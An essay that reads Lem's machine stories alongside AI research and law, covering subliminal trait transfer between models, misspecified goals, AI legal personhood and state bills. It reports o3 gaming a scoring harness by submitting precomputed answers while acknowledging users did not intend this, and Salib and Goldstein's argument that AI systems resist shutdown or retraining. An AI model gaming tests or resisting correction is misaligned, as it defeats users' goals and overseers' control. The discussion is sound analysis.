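Lem defended several of Diagoras's opinions in *Summa Technologiae* the same year, so Diagoras is not simply a crank. Lem writes there that nobody will make artificial people because nobody needs them. Someone who wants a machine cleverer than himself cannot write out a plan of action for it, since the plan would limit its intelligence. He needs a "black box", a device that gives the right results although neither he nor anyone else knows how. Lem mentions an experiment in which someone fed iron powder to a colony of single-celled animals and steered them with a magnet, and he suggests colloids as another material. But he dismisses the revolt of the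 thinking machines as an old satanic myth, whereas in the story every machine revolts at once.

Diagoras wonders why the fungoids resist his influence, and for them at least, the story contains a reason that he overlooks. He selected a material for its ability to neutralize and escape outside influences, and kept the two specimens that developed best. Although he gave them no instructions, these choices had much the same effect.

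### Messages in numbers

Black boxes of this kind are now common, because developers train language models instead of programming their behavior step by step. A blog post, *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with trusting evolution over deliberate design.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect in such models that sounds much like the fungoids' conversation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The numbers contain no reference to cats, yet the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the trait the student picks up is often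 the teacher's or a related one.

As in the story, people carry a message they cannot see when they take the numbers from one model to the other. The similarity ends there, because the numbers go only from teacher to student, the researchers chose the trait, and nothing suggests that the teacher is trying to communicate with the student.

The researchers also have a control, which Diagoras lacks. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a model without the trait produces numbers from the same prompts, and all the sets go through the same filter, so the students' training data differ only in the teacher. Researchers still dispute the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Slow Decay and Silenced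 Expression* (2026) lists several other hypotheses. It also cites a finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues that ordinary language can carry a trait between models of different design, which number lists mostly cannot.

### What the Phools asked for

The people in "The Twenty-fourth Voyage", called Phools in the English version, were divided into priests, factory owners and labourers. By their own account, they lived in harmony until an inventor built machines that needed no workers. The labourers lost their wages and starved beside warehouses full of goods they could not buy. The supreme law protected every citizen's free initiative, so nobody could make the owners share. Someone proposed giving the labourers part of the profits, but an archpriest objected that handouts would degrade their souls. When the hungry crowds began to make threats, the ruling council, the Plenum Moronicum, commissioned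 a machine to govern in its place.

The inventor asks sensible questions before he starts. The council tells him that the machine may not command or forbid anything. It may change the conditions of life, but only by offering possibilities from which citizens choose freely. He points out that this covers only the method and asks about the purpose, which is to establish perfect and absolute order. One of the owners adds that the machine's work should also be pleasant, even to the most refined taste. On the day it starts, the council gives it absolute power over the country.

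Nobody says what sort of order they mean, or that the citizens should have enough to eat and be alive at the end. Nobody keeps the right to change the instructions.

The machine first sends out small black robots, who politely buy up everything in the warehouses, to the owners' delight. Then it builds a palace of marble, gold and rock crystal and announces that anyone who wishes may come in. For fifteen days crowds pour through the gates to the sound of military bands, while the robots hand round food and drink, but nobody comes out. At the back of the palace, the robots collect shiny discs and lay them out in patterns across the fields. The inventor, who was one of the first to go in, has become a disc himself, and his son rolls him before the council.

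The Phools cooperate for various reasons, though a blurb on PaperBackSwap describes them as "docilely cooperating in their own destruction". The labourers are hungry and curious, and do not know what is inside. When somebody finally shouts that it is a trap, the last few hundred run away and nobody stops them.

The council protests and orders the machine to stop. The machine pauses to explain that the Phools are a mess because they are tall or short, fat or thin, their limbs stick out, and they wander about looking at flowers. It says it is turning them into solid, durable shapes and arranging these symmetrically, and that it has taken only those who chose to enter. The council confers and decides that the machine has broken no law.

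Under the next offer, anyone who wants a neighbour or relative to become a disc need only tell the black robots, who will fetch that person. Everyone fears that someone else will call first, so they all call at once, and by morning only a handful are left. They are waiting on the palace steps when Tichy lands. He asks why they never rebelled, and one replies angrily that the machine respects their freedom. Then the gate opens and they hurry in.

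The survivor is wrong about this. Robots that take people away on a neighbour's word are using force, and the machine was not supposed to use force. The machine kept to its instructions only if "free initiative" means the initiative of the person who calls the robots, and the council never said whose initiative counted.

### Wishes granted to the letter

The council's order is a misspecified goal, an instruction that a machine can follow to the letter while defeating the council's intentions. The machine has to find the most orderly arrangement it can reach through voluntary choices, and discs are more orderly than people. Neither the goal of order nor the requirement that choices be voluntary gives any weight to staying alive, so killing everyone counts as no loss.

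Norbert Wiener had already warned about this in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), using W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a charm for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener wrote more generally that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want. In Bostrom's later examples of the same problem, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins, and one with the goal of producing paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips.

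Bostrom's machines get their way because they are much cleverer than people and can outmanoeuvre them. Lem's machine doesn't need to outmanoeuvre anyone. It answers the council's questions frankly and even halts when told to, but the council gives up after one conversation, so the story hardly shows that nobody could have interfered.

Something similar happens on a small scale in tests of real systems. In June 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program but instead found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and submitted it, which produced a false test score. Lem's machine shows no sign of knowing that the council meant anything else, but when METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended such behaviour, it said no every time. This suggests that a machine may be able to say what people want and still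 not do it.

A better specification might have saved the Phools, but it would not help Diagoras, who refuses on principle to write one. He does expect trouble, and spends a fortune on armour, bars and unbreakable glass. The Phools' council expects an obedient machine and takes no precautions.

### Satire or forecast

There is a good case for reading the Twenty-fourth Voyage as satire rather than as a prediction about machines. Its robots dress in brocade, grease their axles with face cream and weep synthetic tears over sad books. The censors saw a satire on capitalism in the callous owners, but the promise of perfect order and the relatives who denounce one another point to Lem's own communist Poland. On this view the machine stands for social planners, and reading it as an engineering forecast misses the joke. Some readers do treat Tichy's adventures as forecasts. hrstraub.ch's *Ijon Tichy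 meets artificial Intelligence* cites the Twenty-first Voyage as an early prediction of the scrap metal now circling the Earth.

But the satire depends on the same mechanism as the warning. Officials who follow a rule to an absurd end are funny only because following a rule exactly can defeat its purpose, and this is equally true when a machine follows the rule. Wiener used a ghost story to make his point. We cannot learn from satire how likely such an outcome is. Lem chose the discs because they are comic and horrible, so they are not evidence of what a real machine would do.

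The story is also about political control, which a purely technical reading misses. Wiener's 1950 book discusses a French friar, Father Dubarle, who imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Wiener worried more that some people would use such a machine to control the rest than that it would seize power itself. The council had that same use in mind. It could have fed the labourers out of the profits, but it asked for order instead. When its members found out what had happened to the labourers, they decided that things were not as bad as they had first seemed.

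## The Washing Machine Tragedy: when a machine counts as a person in law

The Phools' council investigates its murderous machine only once and decides that it has broken no law. In "The Washing Machine Tragedy", the United States Congress passes law after law about thinking machines, and almost every one creates a loophole that the next has to close.

### From laundry to gang war

The story begins with two rival manufacturers, Newton and Snodgrass. (Newton is his name in the 1982 translation, whose opening appears online as Lem's *Competition* (2008). Other versions, such as the Hungarian *Mosógéptragédia* (2012), call him Nuddlegg.) Newton's washing machines sort, iron and darn the laundry and embroider moral maxims on the towels. Snodgrass responds with a machine that composes verses to embroider, then one that keeps the family talking during breaks in the television programmes. Newton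 takes out full-page advertisements asking whether people want a washing machine cleverer than they are. Snodgrass ignores him and brings out a machine that does the children's homework and interprets dreams, so Newton gives in and builds a machine that writes poetry.

A machine that gives lectures sells so badly that Snodgrass's capital falls by 35 per cent in a quarter. He then pays $350,000 for the right to build washing machines shaped like film stars, aimed at bachelors, and his takings rise by 87 per cent. These machines hold only about a dozen handkerchiefs because other equipment fills the rest of the space.

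Each man keeps adding whatever might sell, without setting out to build a person, until the machines can act for themselves. They hold secret meetings, lead young people astray and join gangs. An armoured model, supposedly for children playing at Indians, can fire on any target after a slight alteration, and a battle between gangs in Manhattan destroys the Empire State Building.

### Who answers for the machine

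Congress's first act exempts owners from liability for crimes that their appliances commit without their knowledge or permission. Owners promptly plot crimes in secret with their machines and plead ignorance when the police arrive.

The rule is not absurd, since courts often ask what a defendant knew. It fails here because the only witness to what the owner knew is his accomplice. Strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if he was not at fault, would remove the owner's reason to pretend ignorance. Nobody in the story suggests it or thinks of suing Newton or Snodgrass.

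Congress shifts the responsibility to the machines instead. The second act gives them limited legal capacity and lets courts sentence them to five to fifty years of forced washing. Courts can also make a sentence harsher by withholding lubricant, or order short circuits as corporal punishment.

The machines are now legal persons, which means they can hold rights and duties under the law. A legal person doesn't need a mind. A company can own a factory and lose a lawsuit, though it feels nothing. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, note that the idea is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV. In a commentary of 1250, he described a monastery as a *persona ficta*, a fictional person, whose rights differed in kind from those of people because it had no soul. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to a river.

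Moral status is separate from legal personhood. A being can have moral status and almost no legal rights, as slaves did. Tichy did not need a court's ruling to care about the mind in Decantor's crystal. Lem's Congress makes washing machines legal persons because it wants someone to blame, and it never asks whether they feel anything.

### Punishing an appliance

A washing machine accused of several robberies comes to court as a heap of wires and coils because its owner has taken it apart. Congress makes it an offence to tamper with an accused machine. Then the police catch a dishwasher that has been wearing its owner's suits, promising marriage to women and taking their money. It dismantles itself in front of the detectives, which erases its memory of what it did, so the court cannot punish it. Congress orders that any machine that dismantles itself be scrapped. Friends of the scrapped machines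 buy the pieces and reassemble them. A senator who blocks a bill against these resurrections turns out to be a washing machine. Since then, officials have tested members of Congress with a two-and-a-half-pound hammer before each session.

These cases are funny because criminal law relies on facts about human bodies that nobody has needed to write down. A human defendant cannot come to court in pieces and recover afterwards. Prison deters people because they cannot get the years back, and execution deters them because it is final. For a machine that can survive its own destruction, even execution is only an inconvenience.

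A washing machine that belongs to a man called Murderson borrows money by telephone in his name and makes indecent proposals to the neighbours. In court it produces an engineer's certificate that it has spells of madness during which it believes it is human. The experts agree, and the court drops the case. The machine then draws a pistol and shoots the prosecutor dead. The court cannot try it, having just found that it is not responsible for its actions. No asylum takes washing machines, so Congress founds some that do. Meanwhile, manufacturers have noticed the demand for machines that cannot be guilty of anything and have started to damage new ones on purpose.

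No law in the story protects machines for their own sake. The ban on tampering exists to secure a trial, after which the state may dismantle the machine. When the machines begin to reproduce, the manufacturers secretly agree to restrict spare parts. Lame and stuttering appliances queue outside the shops, and after dark robbers strip peaceful robots in the street and leave the empty casings on the pavement. Because the law doesn't recognize the machines as victims, they have to complain as customers, so they picket Congress and demand that it enforce the antitrust laws.

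### Machines as owners and as property

Legal capacity brings the machines constitutional rights. They form societies, and Newton gives them 30 per cent of the seats on his board. Congress becomes alarmed and forbids them to own land or hold copyright, so gifted washing machines hire less gifted human writers and publish under their names. Finally, an act named after thirteen legislators provides that a thinking machine belongs to whoever made or bought it, never to itself, and that its offspring belong to the owner of the parents. American slave law similarly gave a child the mother's status.

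Rich machines carry on much as before behind companies with human directors, and people earn money by renting out their legal personality. The electric millionaires even employ human laundresses. The story's most practical point is probably that a ban on ownership stops a machine from holding property in its own name but does little about a machine that tells the nominal owner what to do.

### The man who became a planet

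The last case concerns Mattrass, a self-taught philosopher who believes that the Creator made humanity only as scaffolding for electronic brains. After consulting eminent lawyers, he flies to the Crab Nebula and turns himself into robots. A police ship later finds a man-shaped object hundreds of miles long, apparently swimming. It breaks into human-sized pieces, which gather into a small planet. When the commander asks whether he is speaking to a robot or a human being, he is told that Mattrass is not a robot, because human beings conceived him, and is no longer human, because he has turned into robots.

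The State Department argues that Mattrass killed himself when he split into robots, that the robots were therefore his property, and that the state inherits them because he left no heirs. His lawyer replies that Mattrass still exists because he continues in the robots, and that no one may confiscate parts of a living body, whether gold teeth or robots. When the Department objects that a living person cannot consist of lifeless parts, the lawyer submits an opinion from Harvard physicists that all organisms consist of atoms, which are not alive. The Department then calls the robots a product of Mattrass, but the lawyer says they are his children and names an electronics engineer as their mother, so the officials have to define exactly how people make children.

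The lawyer's strongest point is that the Department wants to count Mattrass as dead so that it can seize the robots, but as alive so that it can charge him. The lawyer's own case has a similar weakness, since the robots can hardly be both Mattrass and his children.

A scholar at a meeting of the bar association proposes that Mattrass is one man who exists in about 300,000 copies. On this view, if one copy commits a crime, a court would have to imprison either every copy or only a three-hundred-thousandth of the culprit.

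At this meeting, Tichy listens to about twenty speakers, who alternately argue that Mattrass exists and that he does not. Someone shouts that there are electronic brains in the hall. The chairman walks around with a compass and has everyone who attracts the needle thrown out, and an X-ray machine detects most of the others. Tichy is nearly thrown out too because of the penknife and tin-opener in his pockets. Eventually only he and the chairman remain. Tichy takes the compass, which swings towards the chairman, and taps him on the stomach, which rings like an iron barrel. He throws the chairman out, walks among the abandoned briefcases, and goes home.

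No one could tell from the speeches which speakers were machines, because the machines argued as well as lawyers do. The only test left was what the speakers were made of, and using it almost got the one human being in the room expelled.

### "Do You Exist, Mr. Jones?"

Lem had already written about a court case over where a person ends in "Do You Exist, Mr. Jones?" (1955). It was his first work published in English, in a magazine in 1969, according to *Functionalism and personal identity* (Karlsen and Granberg, 2021). After a series of crashes, the racing driver Harry Jones has replaced his body bit by bit with artificial parts from the Cybernetics Company, and he has not paid for them. The company sued him once while half of his brain was still his own, and lost because removing the parts would have killed him. It has since replaced the other half, and now claims that Jones no longer exists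 and that the object in the courtroom is a collection of its goods.

The company also accuses him of fraud, and Jones, who conducts his own defence, uses this charge to argue that the company has no case. If he is a person, he says, nobody can own him, and repossessing him would be murder or slavery. The company cannot sue him if he is only plastic and steel either, because then he cannot have planned to cheat anyone. The judge says the court must clear up some fundamental details, and adjourns.

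The dilemma is slightly weaker than Jones makes it. The company could withdraw the accusation of fraud and ask for its goods back. Jones is right that treating someone as both person and property would be slavery, but judges have accepted it. Courts in the American South tried slaves for crimes while the law also treated them as their masters' property, a combination that James Madison described in *The Federalist* in 1788.

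His better argument, which Karlsen and Granberg draw out, is that if Jones's life ended when the last operation replaced the second half of his brain, then the company killed him. But the company says it operated for humanitarian reasons.

They also compare the story with functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between perceptions, other mental states and behaviour, regardless of its material. Hilary Putnam began to develop it in 1960. By that standard, Jones could survive in plastic if his new parts played the same role as the old ones. They do not quite do so, because his new brain hums so loudly that it keeps his brother awake, and it makes him count railings and cats. But people acquire odd habits after head injuries without ceasing to exist, and Jones remembers his father and the 87 races he drove. It is harder to tell whether those memories came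 from his old brain or whether the company installed a good imitation.

### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament raised an idea similar to the second act in Lem's story. It asked the European Commission to consider whether, in the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution listed this as one option alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

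More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018, arguing that it overrated what robots could do. They also argued that a robot with the status of a natural person would gain human rights, and that the status of a company presupposes people behind it who direct it. That November, experts who drew up a plan for a Polish national AI strategy wanted the country to oppose legal personality for AI. By October 2020 the European Parliament itself saw no need for it. The EU has instead extended its rules on defective products to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the new rules.

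An electronic person would give a victim someone to sue when no human was at fault, but it would not guarantee any money. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose paper features in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, and could therefore divide their business among many entities that each hold hardly any funds. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can make all of them do harm at once, while the developer bears little of the cost. Electronic personhood would therefore settle who the defendant is, but owners could still use machines as a shield, as they do in Lem's story, and would have a business reason to multiply them as Mattrass does.

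### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that a powerful AI system has a reason to resist people whose goals differ from its own, because they can switch it off or retrain it, and that people who expect resistance have a reason to act first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Both sides could then gain from trade, and neither would have a reason to attack if the trade were worth more over time than an attack could win. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems feel anything.

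Lem's Congress takes away almost exactly these rights, and his machines respond by evading the law, which fits Salib and Goldstein's reasoning. But the electric millionaires with their human servants illustrate the objections to it. Trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants, and a population that can copy itself and work without rest may soon own most of the wealth.

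Hoel and Aguirre fear this outcome. They argue that almost any right for AI, including the right to run companies without people, would gradually lead to a "rights monster" that leaves humans powerless. They also think that human-like personhood belongs to a single conscious subject that lasts over time, whereas today's leading AI systems work more like swarms. On that view, the 300,000 robots in the nebula would have a weak claim to it, even though they used to be a man.

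They propose registering AI systems, making their decisions readable in court and keeping them under the control of natural persons. This would deal with the machines that hide behind companies, provided that the person in charge actually controls the system. The people in the story who rent out their legal personality would satisfy such a rule on paper. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself, which makes the problem more pressing.

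### American states say no

Idaho denied AI legal personhood by statute in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In April 2026 Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The votes were 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and the bill then went to the governor. Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states with explicit prohibitions in November, and Tennessee is the most likely fourth.

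Other bills have fared worse. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but by June nearly all of the state's attempts to regulate AI had stalled, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from being spouses, managers or property owners. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) expected no AI rules to pass before the December deadline.

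Cody Maynard, the sponsor of the Oklahoma bill, wanted to make sure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Lem's first senator would have understood this reason. A ban does achieve that. No court under such a law would sentence a washing machine, so no one would have to decide whether it was sane or whether to scrap it. But the ban alone does not settle who pays when the owner knew nothing and the maker was careful.

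Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 go further. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel announced a bill under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Owners who plot with their machines could then be convicted if a prosecutor proved the plot. A New Jersey bill treats chatbots as consumer products and could make their providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It was still in committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Lem's Congress overlooks this kind of strict liability, which might have deterred Newton and Snodgrass from building washing machines that did more than wash.

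Some of the bills also make claims about minds. Ohio's would declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness. Tony Rost, who wrote the piece in The Regulatory Review, accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that the laws and bills have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some inner experience within a decade. He suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them.

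The declarations are also unnecessary. Legislatures deny legal personhood to dogs without pretending that dogs feel nothing, and they could do the same with AI.

The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of eleven kinds of thing that cannot be persons, among them AI, weather and astronomical objects. Mattrass, a planet made of robots, would count as both an AI and an astronomical object. His lawyer would answer that his client is a human being who has changed shape, and Jones would say much the same about his plastic and steel. A rule that AI is not a person does not help the judge in either case, because the judge must first decide whether the defendant is an AI.
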